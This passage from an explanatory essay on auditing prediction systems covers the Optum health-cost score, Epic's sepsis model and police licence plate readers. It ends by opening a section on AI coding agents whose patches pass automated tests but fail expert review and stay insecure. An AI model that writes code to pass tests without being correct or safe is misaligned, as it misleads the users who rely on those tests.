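where E[*Y* | *R*, Black] is the average of *Y* among Black patients with score *R*. The result depends on what the auditor uses for *Y*.

The score did well with cost as *Y*. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the score against cost would have passed it. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

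The score failed the check when *Y* was illness, because Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software predicted spending accurately, but the hospital was using spending as a proxy for need.

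The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since a clinician has to see a patient to record a diagnosis. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients but more emergency visits. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded as a result, the true gap was larger than the measured one. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

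### What a better proxy changes

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the White patients just above the cut-off with the Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the two patients at the margin were equally ill.

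The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could have known in advance. Training a model to predict a closer measure of need than cost produced a smaller rise, though *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the simulation's whole rise to that change. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each model learned to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%. Avoidable cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

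| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the predicted outcome from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would have seen three fairly similar models.

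The hospital's doctors corrected very little of the bias, although they could see more than the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's actual enrollment rate, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same bands would have given 26.9%.

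The manufacturer did not contest the finding. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), two New York state departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, about the algorithm.

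Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may simply certify that objective. Here the auditors could question the objective because the records included a second outcome to compare with the first. An auditor who received only scores and costs could not have found the fault.

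### The Epic Sepsis Model

The other score predicts sepsis. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses data in each patient's record to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff receive an alert.

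Researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such a score separates patients. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Unlike precision, the AUROC doesn't depend directly on the base rate.

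Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The developers had used data from three health organisations, so a hospital elsewhere could carry out an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other.

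By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its precision was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert less than doubled the odds of sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it caught only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of sepsis cases.

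Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the choice of outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when.

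Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Sepsis may also have been harder to predict at Michigan. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. But those hospitals had the model too, and nothing in Epic's figures indicated that it might work less well there.

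### Predictions made after doctors had acted

The 2021 study counted every score up to the moment when a patient met the definition of sepsis, by which time doctors have often begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting it. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, including 3,766 with sepsis. The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition.

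| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, patients and definition of sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than chance, and its precision is about equal to the 4.9% base rate.

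A score can look good because it picks up the doctor's own suspicion from the record. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a doctor sees that a patient is confused and feverish, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Both orders go into the patient's record. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so at 2:15 the score rises and an alert goes out. At 3 p.m. a laboratory result comes back, and the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis. An ordinary evaluation credits the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor had ordered treatment before the alert. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

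Prediction may also be harder for any model early in a stay, when the record contains less data, so leakage may not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing that doctors had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 shows how much harder early prediction is, leakage can explain only about 0.06 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that early sepsis was hard to predict from these records even for a model that had no data on doctors' orders.

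The strictest test may also be too strict. Doctors order antibiotics and fluids for many reasons, and a quarter of the antibiotic orders for sepsis patients came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis definition. Some of those doctors were probably treating something else, so a later alert could still have given them new information.

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published on its positive effect on patients. This kind of evidence is reasonable to cite, because a score with a poor AUROC could still help if it made staff look at patients sooner, but the effect on patients is difficult to measure.

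### When an alert changes the outcome

Once doctors act on a model's alerts, those alerts partly determine the outcomes in the records, which can make the model look worse or better than it is.

A sepsis model looks less accurate when treatment works. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without treatment. The alerts lead doctors to treat these patients, which prevents 10 of the cases. The records then show sepsis in 10 of the 100 flagged patients, so the measured precision falls from 20% to 10%.

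A sepsis score looks more accurate when its alerts help to create the diagnosis. Researchers most often use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires organ failure and a suspected infection. Studies that apply it to electronic records usually treat an infection as suspected when staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to do both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient is counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats never meets the definition, so failing to flag them also counts as a success. The insurer had the same problem with the frauds it never investigated.

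Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the hospitals they studied were already using the alerts. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived. They describe the ideal solution as silent testing, in which the software calculates scores and stores them where clinicians can't see them, so the scores can't affect treatment. This wasn't feasible in their study because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

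A silent test measures how well a model predicts, but it can't show whether the alerts help anyone. To find out, a hospital can calculate scores for all patients but show the alerts for only a random half. Any later difference in deaths between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, is due to the alerts. The half without alerts also serves as a silent test. But the same doctors treat both groups, and after a month of alerts they may look harder for sepsis in everyone. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but needs many more patients.

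A hospital group that has already decided to adopt a model can still test its effect by introducing it in stages. The group switches the alerts on at one hospital after another, in random order, and at each date compares the hospitals that have them with those still waiting. If better nursing is reducing sepsis deaths everywhere, deaths fall at both sets of hospitals, and the comparison removes the trend. Comparing one hospital before and after the change cannot separate that trend from the effect of the alerts.

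Randomisation also doesn't help if alerts can change which patients are counted in the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found only one study that showed a possible improvement in patient outcomes from Epic's model. In that before-and-after study, Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are watching for sepsis will diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also diagnose 50 mild cases who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 13%, though the number of deaths is the same. Counting deaths among all patients, not just those diagnosed with sepsis, avoids this problem. Time to antibiotics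 can be measured sooner, and Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a sepsis alert that aimed to shorten it, but it is only a proxy for survival.

Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same danger, because the care programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

### How Epic's revised model performs

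Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its outcome instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital system retrain it on local patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Three evaluations from 2026 cover large numbers of patients. The third is *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues. All the figures in the table are based on a version of the Sepsis-3 definition, with each patient's stay counted as one case.

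| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four US health systems | Mass General Brigham, nine hospitals | Tufts Medicine, three hospitals |
| Patient encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Alerts visible to doctors | Yes | No | No |
| Model retrained locally | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60% | 82% | 62% |
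| Precision at that threshold | 13% to 26% | 11% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues ran the old and new models on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. The original's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, with a precision of 7% to 14%. This time Epic's own figures, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

It also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they stopped at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. A drop of 0.14 is large, though they call the overall degradation insignificant. Lactate was also the most common first sign of suspicion in the earlier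 Michigan study. A different measure of precision rose in the same test, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

Easy cases partly explain the high AUROCs. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that didn't lead to admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Distinguishing minor injuries from organ failure raises the AUROC but doesn't help doctors much. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms for this group, the model flagged 36% of patients, and about one flag in five was correct.

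Results also depend on whether a study counts patients or hours. The usual method gives each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. But staff receive alerts hour by hour, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked, at each hour of a stay, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts had muted later, correct ones.

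Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining, and they expect retraining would improve it. By similar hour-by-hour measures, the retrained versions in the other two studies had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over horizons of four to twelve hours. But Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

Local conditions also change what a score means. One of Wong and colleagues' sites had to set the alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, which left 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan with no usable score before they met the definition of sepsis.

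Patients may meet the Sepsis-3 definition too late for it to be a good target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the definition. The median warning in Dutta and colleagues' study came only 3.4 hours before, so a model could meet its official target and still alert doctors hours after they would have wanted to act. The survey may overstate this gap, since clinicians may be quicker to treat when reading about sepsis than they would be on a busy ward.

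None of the three evaluations measured whether the revised model saves lives. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to do so, and Dutta and colleagues call for further research on the model's clinical effect. Hundreds of hospitals therefore have good evidence that the new score ranks patients better than the old one, but very little evidence of how its alerts affect patients.

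## Police licence plate readers: accurate cameras and wrong alerts

It is much easier to tell whether software has read a licence plate correctly than whether a patient has sepsis, because anyone can compare the photograph with the text. But a correct reading can still lead to a wrong alert, because the police may have listed the wrong plate or left a plate on the list after the owner got the car back. Two Californian police departments have published figures on their alerts. In Roseville, the software had misread the plate in most alerts. In Los Angeles, officers confirmed that 161 readings were correct, but the cars turned out not to be stolen.

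### From photograph to stop

An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera on a pole or a police car, with software that turns photographs of plates into text. The best-known American supplier, Flock Safety, has 7,000 police agencies as customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that the company's cameras process about 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

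Several things happen between the photograph and a traffic stop:

1. The camera photographs a passing car.
2. Software reads the characters on the plate. Each result is called a read.
3. A program compares the read with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find, such as those of stolen cars.
4. If the two match, the system sends an alert to a dispatcher or a patrol car.
5. A person checks that the plate in the photograph is the listed one and that the police still want the car.
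6. Officers find the car and decide whether to stop it.

Step 2 uses machine learning to read the plate. The other steps are mostly database work and human judgement. A mistake at any step can lead police to stop an innocent driver.

### Roseville's count of misreads

The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. Carscoops, which summarised police records obtained by Business Insider, reports that the alerts came from Flock cameras in 2023 and 2024.

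This was a good test of the reading step because the photograph showed the correct reading and Flock had no control over the comparison. The department had an interest in defending its use of the cameras, but a 71% error rate doesn't help that defence.

Some of the errors were systematic. According to TechSpot, the software misread one driver's plate at least six times, reading a 9 as an 8 each time, so the 1,011 misreads involve fewer than 1,011 cars. The errors also continued after the period the department analysed. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public relations firm.

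The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its rules require a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate, then ask the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. Officers who find the car must look at the physical plate and read the number back to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department has confirmed that a criminal violation is still active. Roseville can check every alert this way because 1,427 alerts in two years is only about two a day.

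Like the insurer's flagged claims, the alerts can't show how many cases the system missed. Carscoops reports that supervisors also complained about plates the cameras failed to read at all.

### Flock's explanation and its accuracy claims

Flock doesn't dispute that Roseville had problems. It told reporters that the city's cameras were unusual because the hardware was older and the department had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock usually recommends. Roseville chose the rear view to avoid recording drivers' faces.

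The department says the 71% figure applies only to automatic alerts and not to the searches that officers run by hand, which are more common. The figure does cover only alerts, but the searches rely on the same readings. If the software has stored a 9 as an 8, a detective who searches for the exact plate number won't find that sighting.

Flock's own accuracy figures are much higher. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, describes the company's claims as in the high 90s. These claims don't all measure the same thing:

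| Flock's claim | What it is a share of | Where it is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% captured | Plates that pass the camera | Red Banyan |
| Over 96% correct | Individual characters | Red Banyan |
| Over 97% correct | Issuing states | Red Banyan |
| 93% correct | Whole plates | Red Banyan |
| 9 in 1,000,000 flagged as inaccurate | Alerts | Security Management |

A plate is read correctly only if every character is right, so software that reads 96% of characters correctly can read a much smaller share of plates correctly. If a plate has seven characters and errors are independent, that share is 0.96⁷, or about 75%. Errors are probably not independent, since a blurry photograph can spoil several characters at once, and more plates would then be entirely right. If errors were independent, the software would need to get about 99% of characters right to read 93% of plates correctly. The two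 claims are therefore compatible, since 99% is "over 96%". But Red Banyan notes that Flock hasn't published the method behind its figures, so nobody outside the company can check them.

The claim about alerts is harder to believe. If only nine alerts in a million were wrong, Roseville would have had almost no chance of finding even one error among its 1,427. Its actual rate was about 708,000 per million. The word "flagged" may explain part of the difference. If officers ignore misreads without reporting them to Flock, the figure measures how often police report errors rather than how often errors happen. Security Management could not verify the claim.

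Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* says that errors are infrequent and that the system withholds low-confidence readings, but it also tells users to confirm a reading before acting on it.

Outside tests could settle some of this. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, reported that Flock would not respond when asked to allow one. Police departments can run their own trials, and Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) advises them to test cameras by day and night, in bad weather, at different speeds and on different kinds of plate. These are sensible tests of how well a camera reads plates, but the guide's criteria don't include the share of alerts that turn out to be right. A department could follow the guide carefully and still be surprised by a result like Roseville's.

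### How a 4% error rate can make 71% of alerts wrong

Licence plate readers can read most plates correctly and still produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads in a month, and 100 of those reads are of plates on the hot list. The software reads 96% of plates correctly, so it recognises 96 of the 100.

It also misreads about 40,000 of the other plates. Nearly all of these misreads produce a number that isn't on the list, so nothing happens. But if 0.6% of them produce a listed number, there will be 240 false alerts.

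| | Plate on the list | Plate not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 96 | 240 | 336 |
| No alert | 4 | 999,660 | 999,664 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

So 240 of the 336 alerts, or 71%, are wrong. The system's precision is only 29%, even though its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity is 99.98%. As with the insurer's fraud flags, the cause is a low base rate, here one listed plate in 10,000 reads.

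More generally, let *b* be the share of reads in which the plate is really listed, *a* the share of plates that the software reads correctly, and *h* the chance that a misread produces a listed number. Then

share of alerts that are wrong = (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)*h* / [*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)*h*]

Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

- If the software reads 99% of plates correctly instead of 96%, there are 60 false alerts and 99 true ones, so 38% are wrong.
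- If only 10 reads in the million are of listed plates, about 96% of alerts are wrong, with no change in the cameras.
- If the hot list doubles in length but the extra plates never pass a camera, *h* also roughly doubles, and 83% of alerts are wrong.

The last case gives police a reason to keep the list short. An out-of-date entry can send officers after the car's rightful owner, and it also adds another number that a misread plate could match.

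The numbers in this example are invented, and other numbers give the same result. Red Banyan's example assumes that one in 1,000 passing cars is wanted and that one in 400 reads of the other cars triggers a false match. At those rates, 71% of alerts are also wrong. Roseville's percentage therefore can't show how well its cameras read plates. The cameras may have been unusually bad, as Flock suggests, or they may have been ordinary and few of the passing cars were wanted.

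Someone could measure the software's accuracy by taking a random sample of 1,000 photographs from Roseville's cameras, including those that triggered no alert, and comparing the plate in each with the software's text. The sample would contain about 40 errors if the software reads 96% of plates correctly, and about 250 if it reads 75% correctly. Repeating the test on cameras in a standard position would show how much placement affects accuracy. Roseville's published figures don't include a sample like this.

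Misreads that trigger no alert are very common. According to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), even at 93% accuracy, 20 billion reads a month would include well over a billion misreads. Almost nobody notices them, because they match no plate on an alert list.

### Los Angeles: correct readings of cars that weren't stolen

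The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the cameras available to the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) made 210,568,103 licence plate reads.

Three companies supplied these cameras. Axon's were in about 1,500 police cars. Motorola supplied 140 roof cameras for police cars, seven trailer cameras and more than half of the pole cameras, and Flock supplied the other pole cameras. The inspector general could examine alerts only from Axon's in-car cameras, because only Axon's application let officers record what they did about an alert. Dividing the number of these alerts by the number of reads would be a mistake, because the reads also came from the Motorola and Flock cameras.

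The Axon data contained about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 unique plates, an average of more than eight alerts per plate. Many alerts were duplicates, because several police cars at one scene would each photograph the same plate.

The police recovered 337 stolen cars without incident. They made 74 arrests after 68 stops. In 46 of those stops they used high-risk tactics, which usually means calling for backup and drawing weapons. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed that the car wasn't stolen.

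Roseville's method would have counted all 161 as correct matches, because it checked only whether the software had read the plate properly. Some of Roseville's 416 correct matches may also have been cars that police no longer had reason to stop. Los Angeles officers can mark a reading as wrong, but the inspector general gave no count of misreads. The two cities' error rates measure different faults, so it makes no sense to rank the cities by them.

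### Which denominator to use

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported an error rate of 32.3%. This comes from dividing the 161 cars that weren't stolen by the sum of those cars and the 337 recovered:

161 / (161 + 337) = 161 / 498 = 32.3%

The inspector general didn't calculate this rate. Dividing the same 161 by all 5,911 unique plates gives a much smaller figure:

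161 / 5,911 = 2.7%

Both calculations are correct, but they treat 4,575 unresolved alerts differently. In these alerts, officers confirmed the reading and the application recorded "no action taken", but nobody recorded whether the cars were stolen. The 32.3% figure excludes these alerts, while the 2.7% figure counts them as if none came from a bad record.

Neither treatment has much to support it. An officer who looked up a plate and learned that the owner had the car back could well have chosen "no action taken", which would hide a bad record. An officer busy with an emergency would leave the same entry after passing a car that really was stolen. If all 4,575 alerts came from bad records, the true error rate would be about 80%. That is very unlikely, but the outcome records can't rule it out.

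So 2.7% is best read as a minimum for the share of plates with a bad record, and 32.3% as that share among alerts with one of two recorded results. Neither figure is the chance that a stopped driver was innocent. The inspector general counted 161 alerts and did not say how many led to a stop. But Straight Arrow News repeated the claim that officers had a one-in-three chance of pulling over an innocent driver, and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that the police had pulled over 161 innocent people.

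Reports from Oak Park, Illinois, come closer to answering that question. According to the Institute for Justice, the village regularly published reports on traffic stops that followed a Flock alert, and in a typical period police released the drivers in a third or more of those stops because of data problems. This figure is a share of stops, which is what matters most to someone driving past a camera. Its similarity to the Los Angeles figure is a coincidence.

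### The wrong suspect in Los Angeles

The alerts behind the 161 errors came from Axon's cameras and application, and officers had confirmed the readings, but many news reports blamed Flock's cameras. Straight Arrow News wrote that Flock's software had issued the alerts, and The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* said Flock had wrongly identified the cars.

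The confusion is understandable, because Axon's evidence database couldn't search for plates, so detectives used Flock's application to search Axon's data. The LAPD also let its agreement with Flock lapse just as the review came out. It gave data ownership, privacy, security and sharing as its reasons. A Flock spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hoped to clear up "misconceptions". The inspector general did criticise the department's arrangements with Flock, but mainly because the department couldn't produce agreements that controlled access to the data, which is a separate problem from wrong alerts.

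The inspector general pointed instead to out-of-date records, such as a plate that stays on a hot list after police have recovered the car. The LAPD checks plates against three lists with different rules for removing old entries. An entry on the California Department of Justice's list stays until the agency that made it removes it. Entries by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department also have no automatic expiry date, while the LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days.

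In its response to the review, which 404 Media quoted, the LAPD said these errors generally came from delays outside its control, such as when another police force or a car's owner was slow to clear a plate. This may be true of many cases, but the LAPD has a 24-hour unit responsible for removing its own stolen-car entries from the state list. The inspector general did not publish a breakdown of the 161 cases by list or by agency, so the department's explanation remains untested.

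### Why the review could not be a full audit

The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers had done. There were several reasons:

- Officers could choose only one result for each alert, even if they had both recovered a car and arrested its driver.
- If an officer chose nothing, the application recorded "no action taken". Ignoring an alert and forgetting to fill in the form looked the same.
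- When several police cars went to the same incident, each crew could record a different result. In 1,182 alerts the recorded action did not match what had happened.
- The application for the roof cameras recorded no results at all.

The published categories also add up to more than 5,911, so at least some overlap or count repeated alerts. For arrests, the inspector general also checked the records against body-camera video, incident details and written reports. This evidence is strong, but it was available for only 68 stops. Watching video of thousands of encounters would take far longer and still not show why a plate was on the list.

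### Wrongful stops

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers, collected cases of wrongful stops and arrests from news reports and court records. It first counted at least 27 cases since 2018, and its list has grown to 37 entries, one of which is Roseville's count of misreads. In nearly two-thirds of the cases it analysed, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake.

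Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2, and police held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Jackson Township, Ohio, in 2023, officers detained an innocent driver because the police had failed to take a plate off a hot list.

Sometimes a wrong alert results from more than one error. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) describes a writer in a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in small characters. The plates reported stolen were 34 03 DTM, but the police entered them as 34 DTM. The software also ignored the small number on the writer's car, so the two matched. Police in Minnesota tracked the car for days before stopping it.

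According to an explanation quoted by Schneier on Security, the system would have sent that alert even if it had read the 10, because police want alerts for partial plates, which are sometimes all a witness remembers. Officers are supposed to notice the difference, so the last safeguard in this case depended on someone asking why the car's plate had two more digits than the one on the list.

In San Diego in 2025, police had no plate number when they searched the system for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. It found a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time. The car fitted the description, and police treated it as the one they wanted. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

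These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear about a family held at gunpoint than about a brief, polite stop, so cases involving guns are probably overrepresented. The share of cases caused by camera misreads may also be a poor guide to how often cameras misread plates. An officer who compares the plate with the alert will catch a misread before the stop, but this won't catch an out-of-date record. A department that checks only the plate will therefore make few stops because of misreads, even if its cameras make many.

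Some departments don't have to make even that check. TechSpot reports that California doesn't require officers to verify alerts, though Roseville and Los Angeles have their own policies. Red Banyan lists Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky as states whose laws require verification.

### Too many alerts to check

Human checks also depend on the number of alerts. Flock's cameras in Oakland produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, more than 620,000 of them for stolen cars or plates, according to a police department report described in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off.

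That is about 3,000 alerts a day. If dispatchers spent one minute comparing each photograph with the listed plate, this would take 50 hours of work a day, not counting calls to other agencies about the cars. Roseville's full procedure would be impossible at that volume without many more staff or far fewer alerts.

The total doesn't show how many of Oakland's alerts were wrong, and it may include many repeats, as in Los Angeles. Grouping alerts for the same plate would reduce the work without hiding any cars. Switching alerts off is worse because it also removes the correct ones, so a stolen car can pass a camera without any officer hearing about it.

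### Finding the step that failed

When officers stop a car and find that it isn't stolen, they know that something failed, but they can't tell what from the outcome alone. A department needs a record from each step to choose the right fix. Better cameras would not have helped with the 161 cars in Los Angeles, and faster updates to the hot list would have corrected few, if any, of Roseville's 1,011 misreads.

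| Step | Example of a fault | Record needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The software takes a 9 for an 8 | The photograph and the software's text |
| Listing | A recovered car stays on the list | Who listed the plate, when, and when the car was recovered |
| Matching | A partial plate matches a longer one | The listed number and the rule that allowed the match |
| Human check | Nobody compares the plates | Who checked, when, and what they found |
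| Stop | Police detain the wrong driver | Whether a stop took place and how it ended |

A shared alert number would let an auditor follow one case through all five records. If the photograph shows a 9 and the text has an 8, the system misread the plate. If the photograph and text agree but the owner recovered the car last week, the list is out of date. Some cases will have more than one fault, as the Range Rover case did, and the records should allow for that.

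A department can also test the whole process. It could add the plate of one of its own unmarked cars to the alert list, drive the car past 50 cameras and count the alerts. This would measure the system's sensitivity, which a review of past alerts cannot do. The department could then report the car as recovered, keep driving it, and see how long the alerts continue.

The inspector general recommended a standard process for documenting traffic stops that begin with an alert. Such records would have shown how many of the 161 alerts in Los Angeles ended in a stop. The LAPD would also need to record which agency listed each plate and when that agency learned the car was no longer stolen, to test its claim that the delays were outside its control.

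## AI-written software: code that works and is still unsafe

Whether AI-written software counts as right depends on the check, as it did for the Los Angeles alerts, which could be right about the plate but wrong about whether the car was stolen. Code is easier to check than most AI output because anyone can read and run it, even if nobody knows how the model came to write it. But a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run commands, writes more code than most users read, so they rely on automated tests. Code that passes those tests can still fail an experienced programmer's review and let an attacker in.

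### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

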